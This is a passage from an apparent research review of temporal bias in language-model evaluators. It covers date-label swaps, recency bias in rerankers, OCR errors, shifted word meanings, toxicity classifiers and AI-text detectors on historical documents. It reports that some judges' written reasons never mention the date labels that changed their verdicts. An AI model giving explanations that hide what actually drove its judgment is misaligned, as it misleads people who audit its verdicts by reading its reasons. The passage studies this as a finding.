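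The formula is only approximate, because the same 100 pairs appear under both labellings. An exact calculation needs the number of pairs in which the verdict changed, and here the two papers are inconsistent. Both define the verdict shift rate as the share of verdicts that flip when the labels swap, but the number they calculate is the difference in selection rates. Suppose that in $x$ of $n$ pairs the judge chose whichever text was labelled 2025, in $y$ pairs it chose whichever was labelled 1950, and in the rest it chose the same text both times. Then

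$$\text{share of flips} = \frac{x+y}{n}, \qquad \text{verdict shift} = \frac{x-y}{n}$$

The shift in selection rate equals the share of verdicts that flipped only if no verdict moves towards the older label. Gemini's 4-point shift on stories could come from four flips, all towards 2025, or from 27 flips towards 2025 and 23 towards 1950, which would mean that half of its verdicts were unstable. For GPT-4o on answers, the selection rates are consistent with anywhere from 30 to 86 flips.

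Even with this uncertainty, GPT-4o's 30-point shift on answers is unlikely to be due to chance. If $f$ is the share of flips and $d$ the shift, the paired standard error is $\sqrt{(f-d^2)/n}$. For GPT-4o on answers, this is between 4.6 and 8.8 points, so the shift is more than three standard errors even at the upper end. Gemini's result on stories could be due to chance, because even in the most favourable case, four flips would all go the same way by chance one time in eight.

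The difference in rates, $x-y$, is the better measure of recency bias, although it doesn't match the papers' definition. Random flips go in both directions, so they tend to cancel out in $x-y$ but add up in $x+y$. The share of flips, $x+y$, would still be worth publishing because it measures how easily any edit to the prompt changes the judge's answer.

The 2026 study also labelled authors as male or female and as black or white, which provides an accidental control. These labels had little effect, with gender shifts ranging from about −6 to +4 points, so attaching a label to each text does not by itself produce shifts of 30 points. The control is imperfect because developers may have trained models specifically to disregard gender and ethnicity.

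### What the written reasons mention

In *The Silent Judge*, the cue acknowledgment rate (the share of the judges' written reasons that mention the label) was zero in every condition. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash attributed their choices to clarity, fluency or completeness, including the choices that changed with the date.

When judging factual answers, two of the six later judges often mentioned the date, Gemma in 46% of its reasons and Qwen3 in 57%. On stories, their rates fell to zero and 5%. The other four judges mentioned it in at most 1% of their reasons on either kind of text. Mentioning the date did not prevent it from affecting judgments, since Gemma and Qwen3 still shifted by 37 and 32 points on the same factual answers.

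A low rate of mentioning the date is not always a fault. If the date changed 30 verdicts out of 100, the reasons for the other 70 could properly omit it. Mentioning an attribute also doesn't prove that it influenced the verdict. The author's ethnicity appeared in 46% of Qwen3's reasons on factual answers, yet the ethnicity labels shifted its verdicts by only 3 points.

Still, with a rate of zero and a shift of 71 points, someone who checked Claude 3 Haiku's verdicts by reading its reasons would have missed the bias entirely. The prompt's output format probably made this worse, because it asks for the choice before the reason, and a model that follows this order has already chosen when it starts to explain.

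### Old text and old authors

The 2026 study also labelled one author in each pair as old and the other as young. If judges simply disliked anything called old, these labels should have worked like the dates. They worked the other way. These are the shifts on stories for five of the judges, in points:

| Judge | Towards the 2025 text | Towards the old author | Towards the educated author |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
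| GPT-4o | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 | 7 | 19 |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 | 15 | 46 |
| Qwen3-235B | 29 | 20 | 74 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 29 | 65 |

All five favoured the newer text and the older author. The age shifts for GPT-4o and Gemini are small enough to be chance, but those for Qwen3 and Claude 3 Haiku are not. These last two also favoured older authors on factual answers, by 17 and 21 points respectively. None of the six judges mentioned the author's age when explaining a judgment about a story.

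The last column shows results when the labels called one author educated and the other uneducated. Qwen3 shifted by 74 points, the largest shift in the study, and Gemma shifted by 35. Education may partly explain the age result, if a judge assumes that older authors know more. Marioriyad and colleagues interpret the age effect similarly, as a belief that seniority brings credibility.

So what a judge has learned about "old" depends on whether the word describes a text, which may be out of date, or an author, who has had longer to learn. Both associations are common in ordinary writing, and a model could pick up both from the same training data. The effects of text date and author age have opposite signs, which also counts against the simplest version of the training hypothesis, in which a model trained mostly on recent text marks down whatever belongs to the past.

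This makes broad corrections risky. An instruction not to penalise anything old might reduce the date effect but enlarge the bonus for older authors. The study changed only one kind of label at a time, so we don't know how a judge would rate a 1975 essay by someone who is now 75. The two effects might partly cancel, or one might dominate.

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, provide an independent check on the age result. They showed 13 open models two tables that described the same invented person, place or product but differed in one fact, such as a date of birth. Each table named a made-up person as its source, with a label such as "aged 58". The researchers measured how much adding the sources changed the probability of each answer, and they presented every pair in both orders.

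Most of the models leaned slightly towards the older source. Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.1 70B leaned towards the younger one, although both favoured older people when asked directly who was more credible. Age had a weak effect compared with whether the source was an institution, as 11 of the 13 models favoured governments and newspapers over individuals.

The study used three age groups. The models rated people aged 18 to 25 as the least credible overall, but differed on whether people aged 40 to 55 or 65 to 80 were more credible. An apparent preference for old authors may therefore be a bias against young ones. A test with only "old" and "young" labels cannot show which it is.

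### Invented dates in search results

Fang and colleagues tested seven models as rerankers, which re-sort the passages that a faster search method has found. For each of 129 queries, a keyword method called BM25 supplied 100 passages, and each model sorted them by relevance in overlapping groups of ten. The researchers then put an invented publication date in front of each passage and had the model sort the dated passages again. The passage at rank 1 got the year 1926, the passage at rank 2 got 1927, and so on to 2025 at rank 100.

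The average rank shift is the mean number of places a passage moved, up or down. The top-10 year shift is the change in the average invented year of the first ten passages. In a separate test, four of the models chose between two passages that human assessors had given the same relevance grade. The researchers then dated the preferred passage 1980 and the other 2025, and asked the models again. The reversal rate is the share of choices that changed. The table gives these four models' results on the older of the two query sets.

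| Model | Average rank shift | Top-10 year shift | Reversal rate (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.0 | 3.9 | 25.2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 2.6 | 2.8 | 21.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.5 | 2.0 | 12.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 1.9 | 0.8 | 8.9 |

On the newer query set, Llama 3 8B made the top ten 4.78 years newer, the largest such shift in the study. GPT-4o's shifts were 1.3 and 1.4 years. Fang and colleagues conclude that recency bias is pervasive and that larger models have less of it.

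#### Why any reshuffle looks like recency bias

The passages in the top ten initially have the ten oldest dates, 1926 to 1935, so any passage that enters from below makes the group newer. If ranks 10 and 11 trade places, a passage from 1936 replaces one from 1935 and the average date rises by 0.1 year. This happens whether or not the dates influenced the model.

In fact the "years" are just ranks under another name. A passage that held rank $r$ before the dates went in has the year $1925 + r$. If $r_i$ is the earlier rank of the passage that is now at rank $i$, the top-10 year shift is

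$$\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}\big[(1925 + r_i) - (1925 + i)\big] = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}(r_i - i)$$

"4.78 years newer" therefore means that the passages now in the top ten came from an average of 4.78 places further down. A random shuffle would give a shift of 45 years.

Fang and colleagues also describe a seesaw pattern, in which the upper part of the list becomes newer, the bottom becomes older, and the middle hardly changes. Random reordering would produce the same pattern. If one slot in ten were refilled at random from the whole list, the top ten would become 4.5 years newer on average, the next ten 3.5 years newer, and the last ten 4.5 years older, with no shift at the middle. The measured shifts for Llama 3 8B on the newer queries are less regular, at +4.8 years in the first ten, +0.8 in the next ten and −2.0 in the last ten, but their direction doesn't show that the model was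 following the dates.

Some reshuffling would also be expected without the dates. The second sort started from the output of the first, so the model was sorting a different list, and a passage that the first sort had left at rank 15 got another chance to climb. The study did not include a second sort without dates, which would have shown how much the order changes anyway.

The significance tests don't solve this. All the results in the table are significantly different from zero, but none of these measures can be negative, so any model that is not perfectly stable will average above zero, with or without a recency bias.

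#### The pairwise test has a similar gap

In the pairwise test, the new date always went to the passage the model had rejected, so every reversal counted as a move towards the newer passage. A model with no preference about dates could still reverse some choices if any added text made it decide toss-up pairs afresh. If 20% of pairs were toss-ups, about half of those would come out differently, giving a reversal rate of 10%, which is higher than Qwen 2.5 72B's 8.9%. Explaining Llama 3 8B's 25% this way would require half of all its pairs to be toss-ups. That seems like a lot, though the pairs were equally relevant by design and the model is small.

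The test lacks a control with the dates reversed, so that the preferred passage is dated 2025 and the rejected one 1980. If a tenth of the choices still changed, those changes would reflect instability, and only the difference between the original test's rate of changed choices and the control's would measure recency bias.

Other work suggests that the instability is large enough to matter. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested eight models that return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. Across most of their tests, an irrelevant change to the prompt flipped 30% of the verdicts given with a probability below 0.6 and 3% of those given with a probability above 0.9. Models probably give many verdicts below 0.6 when they judge pairs of equally relevant passages.

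Changing the date in a prompt can also affect a model's answers on tasks where recency is irrelevant. *Dating the Model* (2026) measured GPT-5.1's accuracy on multiple-choice questions over one week, as the date in the provider's hidden prompt changed daily. Accuracy varied by up to 4%. Asking a model to reason step by step did not help, and it made Llama 3.1 8B's answers more sensitive to the date. *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026) collected models' answers to the same prompts under different dates and had another model compare them. The judge picked a winner in 61% to 73% of cases where the two answers differed, and never when they were identical. In both studies the date was only the supposed date of the conversation, so a preference for newer documents does not explain the changes.

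#### What survives

The reranking study shows that rankings change after a second sort with dates attached. I read its figures as rough upper limits on the recency bias, because an unknown part of the change is due to instability in the rankings. The claim about model size is weaker than it looks. Larger models may be steadier in general, which would improve their scores on all of these measures even if their recency bias were the same.

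The largest moves are harder to attribute to random variation. In one ranking by GPT-3.5 Turbo, a passage moved 95 places. If the groups were sorted from the bottom of the list to the top, as is usual, a passage could climb the whole list in one sort but fall only a few places, so this one must have risen. It would have started near rank 100, with one of the newest dates, and been ranked near the top of one group after another. Recency bias would produce that kind of climb. But this is a single case, picked from thousands of passages because it moved the most, and the second sort may have moved up a good passage that the first had overlooked.

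The direction of the bias is plausible mainly because it also appeared in the label swaps, where each text had the newer date once, so random flips could favor either date. GPT-4o was tested in both ways, and since it shifted by 30 points on factual answers, at least some of its movement in the rankings was probably a response to the dates.

### When a newer date deserves weight

Preferring text labeled 2025 to text labeled 1950 can be reasonable. Someone who can't check two medical explanations has good reason to trust the newer one. In the error formula, the date may change the deserved score as well as the model's score.

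The stated date is useful only when the judge can't tell from the text whether a claim is right. If one answer attributes most stomach ulcers to stress and the other to bacteria, a judge with the relevant medical knowledge can mark the first down for its content, and the date adds nothing. ELI5 questions call for simple explanations of mostly familiar subjects, so I expect a capable model to need the date in only a minority of cases. If an answer labelled 1950 mentions smartphones, the judge should distrust the label.

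Developers want models to use dates when answering questions whose answers change over time. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) studied cases in which an outdated document led a model to abandon a correct answer. With accurate dates and a rule to prefer the newer document, such errors fell from 16 in 66 cases to none for GPT-4o, and from 27 in 77 to none for a Claude model. In a more realistic test, the improvement was 4.6 to 10 percentage points.

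The same reliance on dates fails when the dates are wrong, and the system in that study never selected the up-to-date document when given incorrect dates. *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA* (2026) gave five models an older and a newer version of each of 595 Wikipedia pages and asked questions about a particular date. The share of up-to-date answers was 38 to 51 percentage points lower when the older version carried that date as its collection date than when the newer version did, although the texts were the same in both cases. The models used the dates sensibly, but the false dates misled them. This is a practical risk for search because, as Fang and colleagues note, website owners often make trivial edits that reset a page's date.

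The 30-point shift on factual answers is some mixture of reasonable caution and error, and the experiment can't separate them. The shifts on stories are easier to interpret, because an early date doesn't make a story worse. If anything, the date might count in its favour, since a twist that is familiar today could have been original then. The shifts on stories, 29 points for Qwen3, 31 for Gemma and 71 for Claude 3 Haiku, are therefore hard to justify.

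Five of the six judges shifted more on answers than on stories, which also suggests that judges give dates some weight as evidence about facts. Llama 3 70B shifted by 37 points on answers and 14 on stories. Only Claude 3 Haiku shifted more on stories. *The Judge Who Never Admits* concludes that open-ended writing brings out stronger bias. That is true of the average over all its labels, but for dates it depends on Claude 3 Haiku alone.

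### Judges released in 2026

The judges in the label-swap and reranking experiments are all old models now. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a label swap comparing 1950 with 2025 on current models, so the best evidence about newer judges comes from experiments with other labels.

Lukassen and colleagues ran a set of standard bias tests on five language models from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and on two older ones, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. They sent each original prompt twice to measure how often verdicts changed on repetition alone, then subtracted that rate from their results. For the 2026 models, the rate was about 2% to 9% on everyday user questions. After this correction, swapping the order of the answers changed at most 6 verdicts in 100 for the newer models, compared with 37 and 21 for the two older ones.

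One of these tests is fairly close to changing a date label. The researchers attributed the better answer to an old model such as Llama 2 7B and the worse one to a current model such as Claude Opus 5.5. A model's name implies its age as well as its quality, so a judge that automatically trusted the newer source should have done badly. None of the 2026 judges reached the study's threshold for bias, which was 5 wrong reactions in 100. However, the prompt told the judges not to favour certain names, and an evaluator in everyday use may have no such instruction about dates.

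An emotional tone or an invented citation still swayed the newer judges about as much as it swayed the older ones.

Popov (2026) found in *Same Text, Different Filename* that labels affect scores. He gave GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon four texts of his own under six filenames, such as "Document_from_Chen" and "Document_from_ChatGPT", and asked them to rate the writing quality out of ten. Each judge scored every combination 152 times. On average, naming an AI system as the source moved the marks by only 0.1 to 0.2 points, with no consistent direction across judges.

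Effects on some individual texts were much larger than the averages. When the filename named a rival company's model, Claude Sonnet 5.5 raised its mark for an article on junior chess by 0.77 points but lowered its mark for a teaching assignment by 0.11. If dates work the same way, a judge's average verdict shift could be near zero across 100 pairs even though dates changed its treatment of some texts considerably. The Gemini models' small shifts on stories might include such effects. The share of flips would have helped to show this, but both label-swap papers define it without calculating it.

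When models choose their own sources, they don't always pick newer ones. *Navigating the Shift* (2026) found that AI answer engines cited more recent pages than Google did. For questions about cars, the median age of a cited page was 148 to 217 days, compared with 493 days for Google. By contrast, *Citing Less Critically* (2026) found that in scientific writing, language models cited older papers than human authors did. For most of the models, the gap was widest in passages that contrasted the paper's own work with earlier research, where it was 2.8 years for GPT-5.1. Neither study isolates the effect of the date, because search tools and the fame of older papers also affect what a model cites.

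## Historical documents and words that have changed or fallen out of use

The label experiments gave invented dates to texts whose wording stayed the same. A real nineteenth-century document differs from a modern one in the text itself. It may contain scanning errors and old spellings, and some of its words may have changed meaning or become offensive. Any of these can distort an evaluator's verdict even if no date is given.

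In Chronologic, Underwood and colleagues use a passage from the 1882 report of the Indian Education Commission, a colonial government body, as a wrong answer to a question about another author's views. The passage begins, "It was Macaulay's advocacy of English education that turned the scale against the Orientalists." The Commission adds that a government Resolution followed Macaulay's "famous Minute" and favoured English over "Oriental education".

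In 1835 Thomas Macaulay, a member of the council that governed British India, wrote a Minute, or formal memorandum, arguing that the government should spend its education money on teaching in English. Officials known as Orientalists wanted to keep funding study in Sanskrit and Arabic. Suppose a library asks an evaluator model to rate the passage out of 10 as a clear account of this dispute.

### Scanning errors

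Most old documents become digital text through optical character recognition (OCR), software that turns the image of a page into letters. Worn type and stained paper lead it to confuse similar shapes, such as "e" and "c". The usual measure of the damage is the character error rate:

$$\text{CER} = \frac{\text{substituted} + \text{missing} + \text{added characters}}{\text{characters in the true text}}$$

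Suppose the scanning software returns "advocaey", "seale" and "Oricntalists" in the first sentence. Only three of its 95 characters (3.2%) are wrong, but three of its 14 words are misspelled. If the rubric includes spelling, an evaluator may mark the Commission down for the software's errors.

An error rate of about 3% is realistic for text recognition on historical newspapers. *Improving Access to Historical Archives with Real-time RAG-based Systems* (2026) reports 3.66% for Apple's software. It also tests language models for correcting the recognized text. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.7 Max gave the largest and most consistent improvements, but the smaller Qwen3 32B raised the error rate of the Apple text to 4.80%.

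A model can also read the page image directly. *Reading the unreadable* (2025) tested this approach on nineteenth-century English newspapers. One model, Pixtral, did far better than four OCR programs, but the other image-reading models failed to beat Tesseract, a widely used OCR program.

Language models also make mistakes that are harder to spot. "Oricntalists" is visibly wrong, so a reader can repair it. But a model that doesn't recognize a reference to a memorandum might change "Minnte" to "Minister", and the result would look undamaged. *Who Warmed the Archives?* (Creanga and Dinu, 2026) cites work by Levchenko on eighteenth-century Russian books, in which models transcribing the pages fell into a "modernization trap" but also made some text too archaic. Both kinds of error change the evidence an evaluator would use to date a text.

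Knowing which words the scanner probably misread would help the evaluator. *Common Corpus* (2025), which describes a large collection of openly usable training text, includes a small model that marks likely scanning errors word by word. An archive could exclude the marked words from any score for style.

### Old spelling and the date of a text

The 1882 passage has modern spelling, but many older documents don't. *Temporal Text Classification with Large Language Models* (Raihan and Zampieri, 2026) quotes an eighteenth-century Portuguese sentence containing "annos", "hum" and "meyo", which are now spelled "anos", "um" and "meio". An evaluator might count the old spellings as errors. They are also good clues to the date, which a model needs to place in order to judge the text by the standard of its time. Modernising the spelling before the evaluation would prevent the evaluator from counting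 it as an error, but would also remove those clues.

Raihan and Zampieri tested how well seven models date texts. They gave each model 10, 50 or 100 tokens from a text and asked which period it came from. One of their three collections holds British writing from 1710 to 1920, divided into three 70-year periods. For comparison, they trained a support vector machine, a much simpler program that learns from dated examples which words are typical of each period.

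They report the F1 score, which combines two figures. Precision, $P$, is the share of the texts assigned to a period that belong there, and recall, $R$, is the share of that period's texts that the model found:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The table shows the average over the three periods, where 1 is perfect. In the last column, the prompt also included five examples with their correct periods.

| Model | 10 tokens | 50 tokens | 100 tokens | 100 tokens, with examples |
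| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.41 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.53 |
| Llama 8B | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Support vector machine | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.78 | n/a |

On 100-token texts, the best large models matched the simple program, and they beat it when given examples. On 10-token texts, the simple program did far better. The two small models scored about 0.15 on 10-token texts. If the periods are equally common, a model that puts every text in the same period would score 0.17, so these two may hardly have been dating the texts. Further training on dated texts raised the scores of the four small models in the study to between 0.65 and 0.75, which shows that the texts contain clues to their dates that models can learn.

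The first sentence of the Commission's passage is only slightly longer than the shortest test. Its content gives an earliest possible date of 1835. But a historian could have written the same sentence in 1950, so the latest possible date has to come from the style.

The test may overstate how well models handle obscure documents, because its British texts come largely from free online libraries, which are common in training data. The example in the published prompt is the opening of *Pride and Prejudice*, and a model can recognise that sentence without having learned anything about the prose of its period. However, the models tested date from 2024, and current ones are probably better.

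A date range can be correct but too broad to be useful. For example, a range of 1850 to 1920 doesn't establish whether a doctor's case notes were written before or after the Mental Deficiency Act of 1913, which gave "imbecile" a legal definition in England and Wales. An evaluator would need to know that to decide whether the doctor used the term properly.

### Words that have changed meaning

A word that looks unchanged can mislead a model more easily than one in old spelling. Austen's bachelor is "in want of a wife", meaning he lacks one, whether or not he wishes for one. In the Commission's passage, the risky word is "Orientalists". Since Edward Said's book *Orientalism* (1978), scholars have often used it for Westerners who write about Asia in a condescending way.

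A reader who takes "Orientalist" in its modern sense might think the passage describes Macaulay defeating people who looked down on Indian culture, which nearly reverses the history. The Orientalists of 1835 wanted to support the study of Indian classical languages, while Macaulay claimed that a single shelf of a good European library was worth all the literature of India and Arabia. An evaluator that misread the word might give the passage a low mark for accuracy, for reasons that sound well informed.

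A current model would probably avoid this mistake, because many books discuss Macaulay's Minute. The risk is greater for a word in an unknown letter, where the model has to infer the meaning from the sentence alone.

Direct tests of this kind of misreading are scarce. *The dynamics of meaning through time* (2025) tests whether models can track how word meanings have changed over the past century. Results varied widely between models. Google's Gemini and the smaller Llama models struggled, and training data quality and specialised training mattered more than model size. But the questions in such a test draw attention to the change, whereas an evaluator marking an essay has to notice without help that a familiar word has an unfamiliar sense.

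Creanga and Dinu also cite two studies by Cuscito and colleagues that tested how well models fill in missing words. MacBERTh, a model trained on historical text, did better than ChatGPT and the general-purpose model BERT on Early Modern English, but worse than both on present-day sentences. This fits the training hypothesis, although supplying a likely word is a different skill from understanding a word already in the text.

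#### Words that became insults

Misreading a word is especially likely to affect a verdict when its modern sense is an insult. In *HALTT*, Franzese, Benamara and colleagues (2026) set out to list once-harmless English words that are now also used as insults, such as "snowflake", "swine" and "mongrel". They assume that recent training text and later safety training tend to make language models treat words that offend today as if they had always offended. They take this assumption from earlier work and did not measure the effect themselves.

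To get around the problem, they asked two Gemini 3 models to pick out the hateful words from a set of 522 twice, first as an early twentieth-century linguist and then as a modern one. They listed any word whose label differed between the two roles as one that might have changed.

The lists varied widely. When the researchers ran the same model ten times, pairs of its lists overlapped by about 20% on average, and some runs had almost nothing in common with the others. Lists from the two models overlapped by about 5%. The researchers kept the 23 words that both models had listed at least once, then removed four by hand.

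The 20% figure makes the models look more erratic than they were. Suppose two runs each list 15 words and share five of them. The overlap is 5 of the 25 distinct words listed, or 20%, yet the runs agree on 502 of the 522 words. The researchers also used a setting that makes the models' output more random. But the disagreements are over exactly the words whose status has changed, so a single answer from one of these models is weak evidence about whether a word was offensive in 1910.

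In an earlier step, the results depended heavily on the prompt. Franzese and colleagues had 2,503 words with both a derogatory and a neutral sense, according to tags in the online dictionary Wiktionary. They gave Qwen3 4B, a small model, the definitions without the words and asked whether at least one meaning was offensive and at least one was not. The model's answer was yes for 21% of the words. When the prompt included quotations from the dictionary and two worked examples, the answer was yes for 97%.

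The researchers rejected the second version because they needed a stricter filter. But according to the dictionary's tags, the correct answer was "yes" in every case. A word can be obviously insulting in a quotation even when its definition is neutrally worded, so an evaluator that reads the word in its sentence should do better than one that checks a list of terms.

All 19 words on the final list moved from neutral to offensive. Franzese and colleagues attribute this to their sources, since they compared old newspapers, which printed few insults, with modern text that included extremist forums. Words can also become less offensive. In *Investigating the Capabilities and Limitations of Machine Learning for Identifying Bias* (2025), a participant from the heritage professions gave "queer" as an example of this, and "mistress" as a word that has become more offensive. A model that assumed old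 words were always milder than they seem today would therefore miss some that were insults when written.

### Terms for people and illnesses that now cause offence

Old documents often contain terms that a writer today would avoid. The 1881 census form for England and Wales asked households to record whether anyone was an "imbecile or idiot", which were then official categories. In 2016 the United States removed "Oriental" from two federal laws that had used it to describe people, though the Commission used it to describe a kind of education.

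#### How far people agree

Determining whether a model judges such terms unfairly requires knowing the right answer, and people often disagree about it. *Capturing Contentiousness* (Brate, Nesterov and colleagues, 2021) provides the best evidence. It presents the Contentious Terms in Context Corpus, which contains 2,715 extracts from Dutch newspapers published between 1890 and 1941, most with a target word from a museum guide to sensitive language. Humanities scholars and 416 paid online workers judged whether the word was contentious in context. They could also answer "I don't know" or "Illegible OCR", options that evaluator models are seldom given.

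Whether a word is offensive can depend on its context. Brate and colleagues give the example of "half-blood", which is offensive when it refers to people but acceptable for animals and plants.

They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{observed}}}{D_{\text{chance}}}$$

Here $D_{\text{observed}}$ is how much the annotators disagreed and $D_{\text{chance}}$ is how much they would have disagreed by labelling at random. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The median was 0.39 when "don't know" and "illegible" answers were excluded. The three groups of scholars agreed more, at 0.46, 0.50 and 0.65. On five extracts where the scholars were unanimous, 93% to 95% of the online workers agreed with them on three, but only 40% and 56% did on the other two.

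A model's label that differs from one person's may therefore just reflect real disagreement among people. Temporal skew would be clearer on extracts where nearly everyone agrees, or if the model's labels consistently leaned one way across many extracts.

The corpus also leaves out some of the hardest material. To avoid badly scanned text, the researchers favoured extracts with common letter or word sequences, which are more likely to have standard spelling. A model could do well on these extracts and still fail on a damaged page from 1890.

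In *Contextual Profiling of Charged Terms in Historical Newspapers*, Brate, van Erp and van den Bosch (2023) studied Dutch newspapers from the 1950s to the 1990s and scored how strongly particular contexts are associated with particular nouns, including known charged terms. *How Contentious Terms About People and Cultures are Used* (2023) covers databases from museums and other sources, and finds stereotypes and slurs even in the preferred names for some entries. It draws on heritage professionals' advice to avoid, explain or replace a term, depending on the case.

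#### Toxicity classifiers on old text

A toxicity classifier is a program that scores text for hateful or violent content. In *Toxicity of the Commons*, Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024) ran historical books and newspapers through a classifier trained on modern web text. The classifier gave higher scores to text with many capital letters and seemed too sensitive to words such as "fear" and "army". They also cite research showing that scanning errors make these classifiers less accurate.

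Word lists are no more reliable for historical text. In one collection of historical newspapers, Arnett and colleagues found many uses of "bitch", all referring to dogs or other animals. C4, a well-known web collection for training models, excludes every page containing any word from a list of obscenities. That rule would remove a Victorian report of a dog show if it used the word "bitch".

Such filters matter for the training hypothesis because, if developers use them on historical text, models see less of it, and the loss is largest where the vocabulary has changed the most. Arnett and colleagues propose a gentler policy that keeps mildly toxic texts in the training data with a warning and replaces only the worst ones with cleaned-up rewrites. This keeps more old text, but the rewrites no longer show how people of the period wrote.

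The researchers also tried three language models as judges of toxicity. Claude 3 Haiku refused most often and gave the highest score to many passages that people scored lower. GPT-3.5 tended to score too low, and Llama 3.1 came closest to the human scores. Adding examples to the prompt made the models judge more harshly, sometimes wrongly. These results show that models can score toxicity too high or too low, but they are weak evidence about current judges because the human comparison used only 15 passages and the models are now old.

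### Offensive, hostile or badly written

A low score for an old document can reflect at least three different criticisms: a term in it offends people today, the writer meant to insult someone, or the document serves its purpose poorly. One of these is often true without the others.

| Text | Does a term offend today? | Did the writer show contempt? | Is it bad at its job? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
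| Commission's report, 1882 | "Oriental" might, in other contexts | No sign of it in this passage | No, the account is clear |
| Macaulay's Minute, 1835 | Its worst remark contains no slur | Yes, for Indian literature | No, it persuaded the government |
| Report of a dog show | "Bitch" would, if used of a person | No | Not for that reason |

A word filter would flag the dog show and miss Macaulay's remark about the library shelf. A model that judges only whether the writer was hostile would classify both correctly, but it wouldn't warn readers about a distressing word in a harmless sentence. Both results are useful to an archive, but neither measures how well someone wrote.

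Arnett and colleagues' scale separates the first two criticisms fairly well. A text gets 0 if it mentions a stereotype or an act of violence objectively, 1 if it implies a prejudice, 2 if it states one openly and 3 if it promotes hatred or violence. Human annotators ignored slurs and offensive terms, so the score depends on the text's argument. Even with this scale, the models gave high scores to almost any description of violent events, so they would probably overrate a plain newspaper report of a battle.

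The Dutch corpus covers only the first question. Its annotators labeled whether a word was contentious, not what the journalist of 1910 meant by it. If a model trained on those labels is used to score "harmful intent", the labels don't support its scores.

Sometimes a reader offended by a term belongs to the same group as the writer who used it. In the study of heritage professionals, one participant described historical members of the trans community who used terms for themselves that are now considered offensive. The participant wanted to keep these terms in catalogues as part of trans history. Replacing them with more polite terms would make the catalogue less accurate.

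*IANEC* (2025), a project on the digital archives of contemporary French writers, uses a hate-speech detector in a way that respects these differences. The detector warns archivists before they come across disturbing material. The archivists, who know the legal position and the authors' work, still decide what the public may see.

An evaluator's rubric often combines all of these questions in a single line for "appropriate language". A low mark could mean that the document needs a content warning, that its author was a bigot, or that the writing is poor. The library in the example could not tell which, and might wrongly conclude that the Commission's report was a bad source.

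### Why AI-text detectors flag famous old documents

In July 2023, news outlets reported that several AI-text detectors had labelled the United States Constitution as machine-written. The cause of this error is almost the opposite of what makes obscure old documents difficult for models.

Many detectors look for text that a language model can easily predict, since models tend to produce such text. *Contra generative AI detection in higher education assessments* (2023) explains that the Constitution appears throughout the training data, nearly always in identical wording. A model has in effect memorised it, so the text has extremely low perplexity and the detector classifies it as machine-written.

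*Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (2024) shows the effect in numbers. The Binoculars detector compares two similar language models, $M_1$ and $M_2$:

$$B = \frac{\log \text{perplexity of the text under } M_1}{\log \text{cross-perplexity of } M_1 \text{ and } M_2}$$

The top line measures how surprising the text is to $M_1$. The bottom line measures how surprising $M_2$'s predictions at each point are to $M_1$, which gives an idea of how surprising machine writing would be in the same place. A low ratio therefore suggests a machine. The developers tried the detector on 11 famous texts, including these:

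| Text | Log-perplexity | Binoculars score | Label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States Constitution | 0.67 | 0.76 | machine |
| "I have a dream" speech | 1.00 | 0.81 | machine |
| Extract from the *Cosmos* series | 2.39 | 0.85 | machine |
| "Blowin' in the Wind" | 1.12 | 0.92 | human |
| *A Tale of Two Cities*, first chapter | 2.72 | 0.99 | human |

With natural logarithms, the Constitution has a perplexity of about 2 and the Dickens chapter about 15.

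Two of the three flagged texts are modern, and Dickens passed easily, so age doesn't explain the results. People have copied both the Constitution and the "I have a dream" speech word for word an enormous number of times. Copying doesn't fully explain the results, though, because the song has a low perplexity and is still classified as human.

An obscure old document should be safer from this mistake. Its old phrasing and scanning errors make it harder to predict, and the Binoculars developers found that even random strings of tokens scored about 1.35, well within the human range. Nobody seems to have run the Commission's report through a detector, but it would probably be labeled human.

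An evaluator that rewards likely text may overrate the Constitution and underrate an unknown letter from the same year, while a detector that treats likely text as machine-written would flag the Constitution and pass the letter. A test of temporal skew that used only famous texts could therefore miss the penalty for old prose.

The 2023 results may not hold for current detectors. Schnell (2026) makes this point in *Who Wrote This?* about a 2023 test of a better-known problem, false positives on essays by non-native English speakers. Seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of the 91 essays in that test. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports that two commercial detectors, GPTZero and Pangram, rarely gave an "AI" label to essays submitted before ChatGPT existed. Those essays were only a few years old and not widely copied, so this result doesn't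 show how the detectors treat historical documents.

### Scoring documents from different centuries

None of these studies asked a model how good a historical document is, and direct tests of such ratings seem to be rare or nonexistent. The nearest evidence comes from Creanga and Dinu, who had six models read old German weather reports and score how warm or cold the month was, from −3 to +3. Climate historians had already worked out the correct values, so the scores could be checked.

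For each period before 1900, the researchers chose 20 reports each from cold, average and warm months, so a change in the mix of months can't explain a change in the errors. The table gives the average error for two of these periods and, in the last column, the temporal skew (old minus new).

| Model | 1500–1599 | 1850–1899 | Skew |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.328 | +0.600 | −0.928 |
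| GPT-5-mini | −0.525 | +0.500 | −1.025 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | −0.483 | +0.258 | −0.741 |
| Kimi-K2.6-Fast | −0.550 | +0.200 | −0.750 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | −0.300 | +0.333 | −0.633 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.683 | −0.008 | −0.675 |

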